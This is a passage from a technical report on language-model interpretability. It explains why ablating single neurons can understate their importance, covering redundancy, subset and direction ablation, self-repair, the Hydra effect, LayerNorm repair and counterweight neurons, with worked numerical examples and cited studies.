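| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the clearest case. Keeping only this neuron reduces the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, which is 86% of the reduction that all six achieve together. But removing it from the full group raises the divergence by at most 0.01, so a ranking by single-neuron ablation would put it level with the other five, even though it is the strongest.

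Removing one of these neurons from the intact model could have an even smaller effect, because the other MLP neurons might provide further support. The effect could also be larger if some of those other neurons push towards the wrong words. There is slight evidence of this from the 8,000 prompts, where zeroing the six neurons alone did more damage than zeroing nearly all the MLP neurons in their layers.

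Shilov and colleagues call the arrangement "redundant voting", in which the neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace each other. However, simple addition could produce the same pattern. Suppose six neurons each add 2 logits in favour of words that start with a vowel, and the rest of the model subtracts 2. The margin is 10 with all six neurons, 8 with five and −2 with none. The probability of a vowel word falls from 0.99995 to 0.9997 when one neuron is removed, but to 0.12 when all six are. Each removal lowers the margin by exactly 2 logits, so no neuron is replacing another, but the first few removals barely change the probability because the softmax is nearly flat at large margins.

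The subset results are KL divergences, which can't show whether the six neurons replace each other or their effects add up. A comparison of joint and individual losses should therefore also use the logit margin. Removing one neuron should leave the margin almost unchanged if the six replace each other, but if their effects add up, it will change the margin even when the probabilities barely change.

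### Removing a direction from many neurons at once

When many neurons carry the same information, a researcher can try to remove the information itself. Neurons add to the residual stream along their output weights, so several with similar output weights contribute to the same direction. If x is the layer's output and d is that direction, with length 1, the component of x along d is x·d. Replacing x with

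x − (x·d)d

sets this component to zero, no matter how many neurons produced it. If three neurons each add 1 along d, ablating one leaves a component of 2, while removing the direction leaves 0.

In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) compared ablating single units with removing directions from a layer's output in a language model with 125 million parameters. A quarter of each MLP layer's parameter budget went to fuzzy-logic units, which compute "A and B" and "A but not B" using truth values between 0 and 1. One unit in the first layer separated common function words and punctuation from content words. Ablating its output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, but removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a unit that tracked sentence boundaries, the ratio was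 228.

Oskin concludes that ablating single units in a redundant network systematically understates their importance, and that researchers should ablate directions instead. The experiment supports the claim that the model uses this distinction, and the tiny effect of ablating the unit shows that the unit isn't necessary. But the ratios may exaggerate the contrast. A layer's output probably varies much more along a direction that represents a common feature than along a random one, so removing it is a larger change. A fairer control would be a direction along which the output varies just as much.

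Unlike ablating one neuron, removing a direction d measures the combined effect of everything the layer writes along d, which could include contributions from many neurons that have little else in common. If one neuron supplies a thousandth of that component, the large effect of removing the direction doesn't make the neuron important. It does mean that the neuron's activation can be good evidence about what the model is using, even though removing that neuron alone would have little effect.

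Removing the logic units from all 12 layers together raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from removing them one layer at a time sum to about 3.5 nats. The difference suggests that the layers partly compensate for one another. The first layer was an exception, since removing its logic units alone raised the loss by 2.23 nats. Removing an equal number of random ordinary units from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the joint damage wasn't specific to the logic units.

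### Units that a network can do without

A small drop can also mean what it appears to mean. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, asked why very wide image classifiers don't perform worse than narrow ones, despite having far more capacity to memorise their training data. Part of their answer is that wide networks develop more units that they don't need. They distinguish two kinds:

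- Prunable units can be removed with little change to the network's output.
- Redundant units have activations that are linear combinations of those of other units in the same layer.

This sense of "redundant" concerns a unit's activation, whereas the earlier one concerned the effect of losing the unit. Casper and colleagues show by construction that a unit can be redundant in either sense without being redundant in the other. They start with a narrow network whose last hidden unit has activation u and outgoing weight θ, so it contributes θu to the output. They then add a second unit in one of three ways.

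| Activations | Outgoing weights | Prunable? | Linearly redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and a copy of u | θ and 0 | The copy is | Yes |
| u and an unrelated v | θ and 0 | The unit with v is | No |
| u and a copy of u | (θ + b)/2 and (θ − b)/2 | Neither, if b is large | Yes |

In the last row, if u = 1, θ = 2 and b = 10, the weights are 6 and −4 and the output is 2, as in the narrow network. Removing the unit with weight 6 changes the output to −4, and removing the other changes it to 6. Both changes are large, although the units carry identical information and a network with just one of them could compute the same output with a weight of 2. Ablating a unit with redundant activations can therefore cause a large drop as well as a small one.

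To measure how many units are prunable, Casper and colleagues ablated random sets of increasing size and found the largest share they could ablate before 20% of the predicted labels changed. To measure linear redundancy, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variance and treated the surplus of units over directions as redundant.

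They repeated this for networks with widths from a quarter to four times the standard size. In all but two cases, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable or redundant units, on average. The exceptions were redundant units in the Inception-v3 networks, and prunable units in ResNet56 networks trained on random labels. Depending on how the researchers set the initial weights, extra width produced mainly prunable units or mainly redundant ones.

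The number of units that were not prunable or not redundant also grew, but more slowly. For example, suppose 40 of 100 units are prunable, and doubling the width multiplies that number by 2.5. The wider network then has 100 prunable units out of 200, and the number of other units has grown from 60 to 100.

If language models behave similarly, a larger share of the small drops in a wide model will come from neurons that the model doesn't need. That would weaken the claim that small drops in large models are generally misleading. But the evidence comes from image classifiers and small networks on artificial data, and a tolerance of 20% allows a lot of damage. A prunable set can also include one neuron from each of many interchangeable pairs. The network still works because the other neuron in each pair remains, so even removing the whole set at once doesn't prove that the removed neurons were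 doing nothing.

### Large effects in large models

Removing one neuron can have a large effect even in a large model. Shilov and colleagues found a copying group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, where removing one neuron raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. After a sentence about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", for example, the group lets the model repeat "Delta". Without the group, the model predicts "location". In the group for "an", removing any one neuron raised the divergence to 0.07 at most. Both groups are in the same model, with the same kind of baseline, so the number of neurons in the model can't explain the difference.

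Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* that removing a few units can destroy a language model's ability to produce text. They studied 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to the input 100 times, ranked the units by how much their activations changed, and zeroed more and more units from the top of the list until perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token) had increased at least tenfold.

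The number of units required ranged from 3 to 45. Six models needed 3, and another six needed more than 10. The slides Qin and colleagues presented in 2026 give a range of 3–10, which doesn't match the table in their paper. The number didn't rise steadily with model size. It was 3 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 45 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 3 again for the 72-billion-parameter one.

These results show that a few units together can be essential to a large model, but they don't show that any single unit is. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qin and colleagues tested every subset of the four critical units.

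| Units set to zero | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 |
| All four | about 1.6 million |

Removing the four units one at a time raises the loss by about 0.09 nats in total, while removing them all together raises it by 11.4 nats. The experiment is therefore some of the strongest evidence that small drops from single-unit ablation can be misleading, though it also contradicts the idea that large models spread every function thinly over many units.

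Qin and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly than this report does. Four units make up 6.43 × 10⁻⁸ of all the units they counted in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so the total is about 62 million, more than 100 times the number of MLP neurons in the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. The critical units are mostly in the down-projection, the matrix that turns the neurons' activations into the layer's output. Each is probably a single number in that output, combining contributions from every neuron in the layer.

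Their tests on the two matrices that feed a gated neuron are closer to neuron ablation. The neuron's activation is the product of the two matrices' results, so zeroing either result normally zeroes the activation. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, zeroing the ten highest-ranked units raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6, while zeroing ten random ones in one of the two matrices left it at 17.9. In the 3-billion-parameter version, zeroing the top ten raised it only from 13.5 to 16.5. These tests also zeroed groups of units, but the gap between chosen and random units shows that some contribute much more than others.

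### Telling redundant neurons from irrelevant ones

A redundant neuron and an irrelevant one both have a confidence drop of zero when ablated alone from the intact network. Removing the redundant neuron does have an effect once the neurons that could replace it are also missing, while removing the irrelevant one changes nothing on the tested inputs, whichever other neurons are missing.

Subset ablation uses this difference. In the example with the maximum, a researcher first zeroes one neuron, which has no effect, and then zeroes the other as well, which lowers the output by 4 logits. For a larger group, the researcher measures the output with every combination of members removed, then compares each pair of combinations that differ only in the neuron under study. The neuron is relevant if the output differs within any pair.

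This needs a control, because a badly damaged network may react to the loss of almost any neuron. The researcher should make the same prior removals, then ablate random neurons from the same layer and compare the effects. It also helps to record how much damage the prior removals did alone. In the test on the neurons for "an", the starting divergence was only 0.06, so the network still made nearly the same predictions.

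The main obstacle is the number of combinations. A group of k neurons has 2^k subsets.

| Neurons in the group | Subsets |
|---|---|
| 6 | 64 |
| 12 | 4,096 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 45 | about 35 trillion |
| 458,752 | a number with 138,099 digits |

Limiting the search to pairs doesn't help much. Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of MLP neurons. At a tenth of a second per pair, testing them all on one batch would take more than 300 years. Testing pairs would also miss larger groups, because if three neurons can each do the same job, removing any two has no effect.

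Casper and colleagues note that finding the largest set of units a network can lose is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Researchers use shortcuts to choose which combinations to test. Qin and colleagues rank the units once and remove them cumulatively, so the number of tests grows linearly with the number of units. This can miss a critical group whose members are scattered down the list. It can also include harmless units that rank above the last critical one, so the group of 45 may be larger than necessary. Shilov and colleagues instead look for neurons that are often influential on the same prompts, which produces groups small enough to test exhaustively. However, two neurons that can replace each other may not both look influential, because the gradient can attribute the whole effect to one of them.

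*HINT* estimates Shapley values by sampling, which avoids having to guess the group in advance. If a researcher restores the neurons of a fully ablated network in random order, a neuron with one exact substitute returns before that substitute half of the time. Its effect is then visible, even if the researcher doesn't know which neuron the substitute is. But one random order for Llama-3.1-8B takes 458,752 forward passes, as many as an ordinary sweep, and a reliable average needs many orders. The neuron's effect must also exceed the noise in a network with perhaps half of its neurons missing. Sampling within one layer or a shortlisted group is more practical for a model of this size, but it will miss any substitutes outside that layer or group.

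## Compensation by other parts of the network

Ablating a neuron can cause only a small drop in confidence because other, redundant neurons were already supplying the same signal. The drop can also be small because later components change their contribution after the ablation and restore part of the lost effect, which researchers call self-repair.

Redundancy and self-repair can occur together. In the earlier example, a network computes the maximum of h₁ and h₂ as h₁ + ReLU(h₂ − h₁). When both activations are 1, the ReLU term is 0. The two neurons are redundant because h₂ already carries the same signal as h₁ and doesn't change when h₁ is zeroed. Zeroing h₁ also raises the ReLU term from 0 to 1, which is self-repair by a later unit.

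### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect on a logit is what its own output adds to that logit, with the final normalisation held at its intact scale. Its total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher ablates the component and lets everything after it respond. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

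self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the component's direct effect)

Suppose a neuron directly adds 2 to the correct answer's logit. Zeroing the neuron changes its direct effect by −2, but later components then contribute 1.5 more than before, so the logit falls by only 0.5. The self-repair is therefore −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5.

The effect on confidence can be even harder to see. If there are only two possible answers and the other answer's logit stays the same, reducing the margin from 4 to 3.5 lowers confidence from 0.982 to 0.971, a drop of 0.011. Without self-repair, the margin would fall to 2 and confidence would drop by 0.101. Self-repair therefore makes the change in the logit four times smaller and the drop in confidence about nine times smaller.

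Self-repair defined this way is a net figure. If one later component restores 1.5 logits and another loses 1.5 because it depended on the neuron's output, the measured self-repair is zero. The definition is also of little use for a neuron that works mainly by passing information to later layers, since such a neuron has almost no direct effect to repair.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family recalls facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. On 1,209 prompts, they resample-ablated one layer at a time at the last token, using its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the intact model's top-ranked answer.

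"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, after they knocked out attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

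Late MLP layers responded too. In the intact model, they often lowered the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was missing. At middle layers, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. A layer's direct effect was most strongly related to the later response at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance in that response. Almost all of the response there came from MLP layers that had been suppressing the answer.

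This model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected teaches models to cope with missing parts. Its ability to compensate is puzzling because no parts go missing in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components, which would reward robustness. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer improves on a running guess, so if an earlier component fails to do a job, a later one that can also do it does it instead. They also mention evidence against this idea, including attention heads with basic functions that later components don't seem to take over.

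### Opposition and recruitment

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that a small total effect can have two very different causes. A later component may cancel part of the signal in the intact network and stop doing so when the signal disappears. Or it may do nothing in the intact network and supply a replacement only after the ablation. The neuron with a direct effect of 2 logits could be in either situation:

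| Contribution to the logit | Opposition, intact | Opposition, ablated | Recruitment, intact | Recruitment, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The later component | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

The measured drop is 0.5 and the self-repair is 1.5 in both cases. Only the later component's contribution in the intact network distinguishes them.

### LayerNorm and erasure neurons

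Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text and when smaller components are ablated. They resample-ablated individual attention heads in several families of language models, using up to a million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of training text. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The network partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit even rose after the ablation.

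Part of the repair came from the final LayerNorm. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides it by a smaller number. If S is the intact divisor and S′ the divisor after ablation, then

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × intact logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. LayerNorm therefore restores 0.29 of the lost 0.5 without any response from later components.

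This repair has a smaller effect on confidence, because LayerNorm also enlarges the logits of the other answers. If the nearest alternative has a logit of 11, it rises to 11.22. The margin then falls from 4 to 3.57, compared with 3.5 if the scale hadn't changed, so LayerNorm restores only 0.07 of the 0.5 lost. Studies that track a single logit can therefore report much more LayerNorm repair than studies that measure confidence.

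The replacement value also affects how often LayerNorm's divisor shrinks. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers, LayerNorm restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this average as only a rough indication, because they limited each token's figure to between 0% and 100% to keep extreme ratios from dominating it.

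They traced another part of the repair to single neurons in the last MLP layer. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in that layer, yet the one that repaired the most on a given token restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

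Different neurons helped repair the effect of ablating a head on different tokens. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens where a head was repaired most. Many other neurons also changed slightly, and their changes largely cancelled out. Picking the strongest neurons separately for each token therefore makes the repair look more concentrated than it is.

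These two studies ablated attention heads or whole layers, so their percentages don't apply to single neurons. The mechanisms may carry over, since later components respond to what is in the residual stream, whether a head or a neuron wrote it. But LayerNorm repair should usually be weaker for a single neuron. If a neuron's output has length 1, the stream has length 100 and the output is at right angles to the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream by only 0.005%. Entropy neurons are an exception because their output weights are unusually large.

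### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues used their pairs of true and false statements to study compensation for single neurons. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carry much of the verdict. They argue that the apparent self-repair is opposition that exists before any ablation, and that ordinary ablation makes this hard to see because it changes the core's signal by a different amount on each prompt.

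To control that amount, they define a dose, λ. For a given statement, let m be the average of the core neuron's activations on the statement and its partner, and let Δ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement itself. Overwriting the neuron with a value v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The neuron's own activation gives a dose of +1. The midpoint m gives a dose of 0, which removes the true/false signal, and the partner's activation gives a dose of −1, which inverts it. Values beyond the partner's activation give doses below −1, which exaggerate the inverted signal.

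The made-up activations below show what happens when a researcher uses zero or the mean instead. The mean of all six activations is 1.5, and the doses are for the true statements.

| Activation on the true statement | Activation on the false statement | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | −5 | −2 |

Zero ablation removes the signal exactly for the second pair but strongly inverts it for the third. The third pair's activations differ by only 1, so a given shift in activation produces a larger dose.

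Replacing the neuron's value with a constant also has opposite effects on the two statements in a pair. For the first pair, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement but +2 on the false one, where it doubles the normal signal instead of removing it. Doses from mean ablation therefore average out to zero when the reference dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but they can be far from zero on individual prompts, reaching a magnitude of 5.1 in the experiments.

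Resample ablation also gives uneven doses. With a balanced set of similar statements, about half of the random replacements come from a statement of the same class and give a dose near +1, which changes little. The rest come from the opposite class and give a dose near −1. This could explain some of the noise in earlier studies of self-repair, though Rushing and Nanda drew their replacements from general text, which isn't divided into two classes.

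### Counterweights and relays

To see how later parts of the model respond, Ahmad and colleagues first set the core to a chosen dose. They then overwrote one later direction with the value it takes on the partner statement when the core has the same dose there. The resulting fall in the logit margin is that direction's contribution, E. It is positive if the direction supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. For doses between −1 and +1, they propose

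E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no true/false signal, and the slope γ measures how much the contribution depends on that signal. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal falls. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

One counterweight in Mistral-7B, a neuron in layer 31, has an own value of −0.393 and a slope of −0.398. The formula gives a contribution of −0.79 with the core intact, −0.39 with the core's signal removed and about zero with the signal inverted. The measured contributions were about −0.76 with the core intact and +0.04 with its signal inverted. The neuron therefore pushes against the correct verdict in the undamaged model, and this effect shrinks as the core's signal weakens.

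| Model | Core neurons | Share of effect lost when the core is inverted | Later directions tested | Reliable slopes | Counterweights | R² at held-out doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 52.7% | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 53.9% | 22 | 17 | 14 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 54.9% | 16 | 14 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 56.6% | 23 | 19 | 11 | 0.65 |

Across the four models, 68 of the 81 directions had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Most of the 68 were MLP neurons, including 35 counterweights and 14 relays. The others were directions in attention heads and one combined direction in an MLP layer.

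The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. The median error was 9% of the direction's range of responses. R², the share of the variance explained by the lines, was between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. For these results, they used the same slope for true and false statements but allowed different own values. With a single own value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each direction's average.

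These predictions are a fairly easy test, because the new doses lie between the fitted ones. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the fitted lines' squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. The response is therefore smooth and roughly proportional to the dose, but it hasn't been shown to be exactly linear. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses levelled off and the lines no longer fitted.

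### Was the opposition already there?

If damage activated a dormant component, that component's contribution might stay flat while the core's signal weakened, then rise once the signal fell below some threshold. Opposition that was already present should instead fade steadily as the signal weakened. The roughly straight lines favour existing opposition, as do the many directions that worked against the correct verdict in the intact models.

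The weights provide similar evidence. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the core's output weights align with each later direction's input weights, which requires no ablation. In each model, directions with closer alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. But alignment can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay, and it correlates with a direction's contribution in the intact model about as strongly as with the slope.

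Some neurons did begin to support the correct verdict when the core was inverted. One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma opposed the correct verdict in the intact model but supported it after the inversion. Overwriting this neuron as well reduced the margin further, by 17% of what the inversion had removed on true statements and 25% on false ones. A neuron can change sides like this without being recruited in response to damage, because a counterweight to the core helps the correct verdict once the core pushes towards the wrong one.

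They also tested the idea on attention heads in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach followed the linear rule, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier researchers had labelled five of them as backups. The strongest by far was a head already known to suppress names that the model is about to predict.

LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the changes in the three neurons checked. This is consistent with the larger LayerNorm effects found for attention heads, because deletion shrinks the residual stream, while inverting the core's signal replaces one activation with another and doesn't necessarily shrink it.

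This experiment provides strong evidence for opposition, but its scope is narrow. The four main models only judged statements true or false, and the researchers measured a single answer token on pairs that the models already judged correctly. They also chose later directions whose output weights were tied to readable words for truth and falsity. A search for other kinds of direction could find a different balance of counterweights and relays, or components that become active only after damage. Ahmad and colleagues say that their results don't rule out such components.

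The linear rule holds for doses between −1 and +1, but zero and mean ablation can produce doses well outside that range. So even if opposition explains the response to a controlled change, it may not fully predict the effect of zeroing the neuron.

The Hydra effect may still be a case of recruitment. Attention layer 20 contributed more after layer 18 was removed, but a counterweight whose own value is positive would also contribute more. Testing a range of doses on the factual prompts would help distinguish the two explanations.

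### What a small drop means in each case

If the later component was already opposing the neuron, the small drop correctly measures the neuron's net contribution. In the earlier table, the neuron adds 2 logits and causes another component to subtract 1.5, so the intact model gains only 0.5. The direct effect of 2 logits would overstate how much the neuron helps the answer. The neuron could still matter more on other inputs, where the opposing component may respond less strongly.

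If the later component compensates only when the neuron is ablated, the neuron supplies the full 2 logits during normal operation. The drop of 0.5 then measures how much the output depends on the neuron when a replacement is available, and understates the neuron's usual contribution. The direct effect is therefore more informative for explaining how the intact model reaches its answer.

The distinction doesn't matter to someone deleting only this neuron, because the logit falls by 0.5 either way. It matters when more than one component is deleted. Removing both the neuron and the later component lowers the logit by 0.5 under opposition but by 2 under recruitment. Removing only the later component raises the logit by 1.5 under opposition and doesn't change it under recruitment.

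Researchers can use these two extra ablations as a test once they have identified the later component. Real components may do some of each, and removing them can trigger further responses, so the results will rarely match the example exactly. Compensation also does not always hide a neuron's importance. Inverting one or two core neurons removed more than half of each model's preference for the correct verdict, even though the counterweights could still respond.
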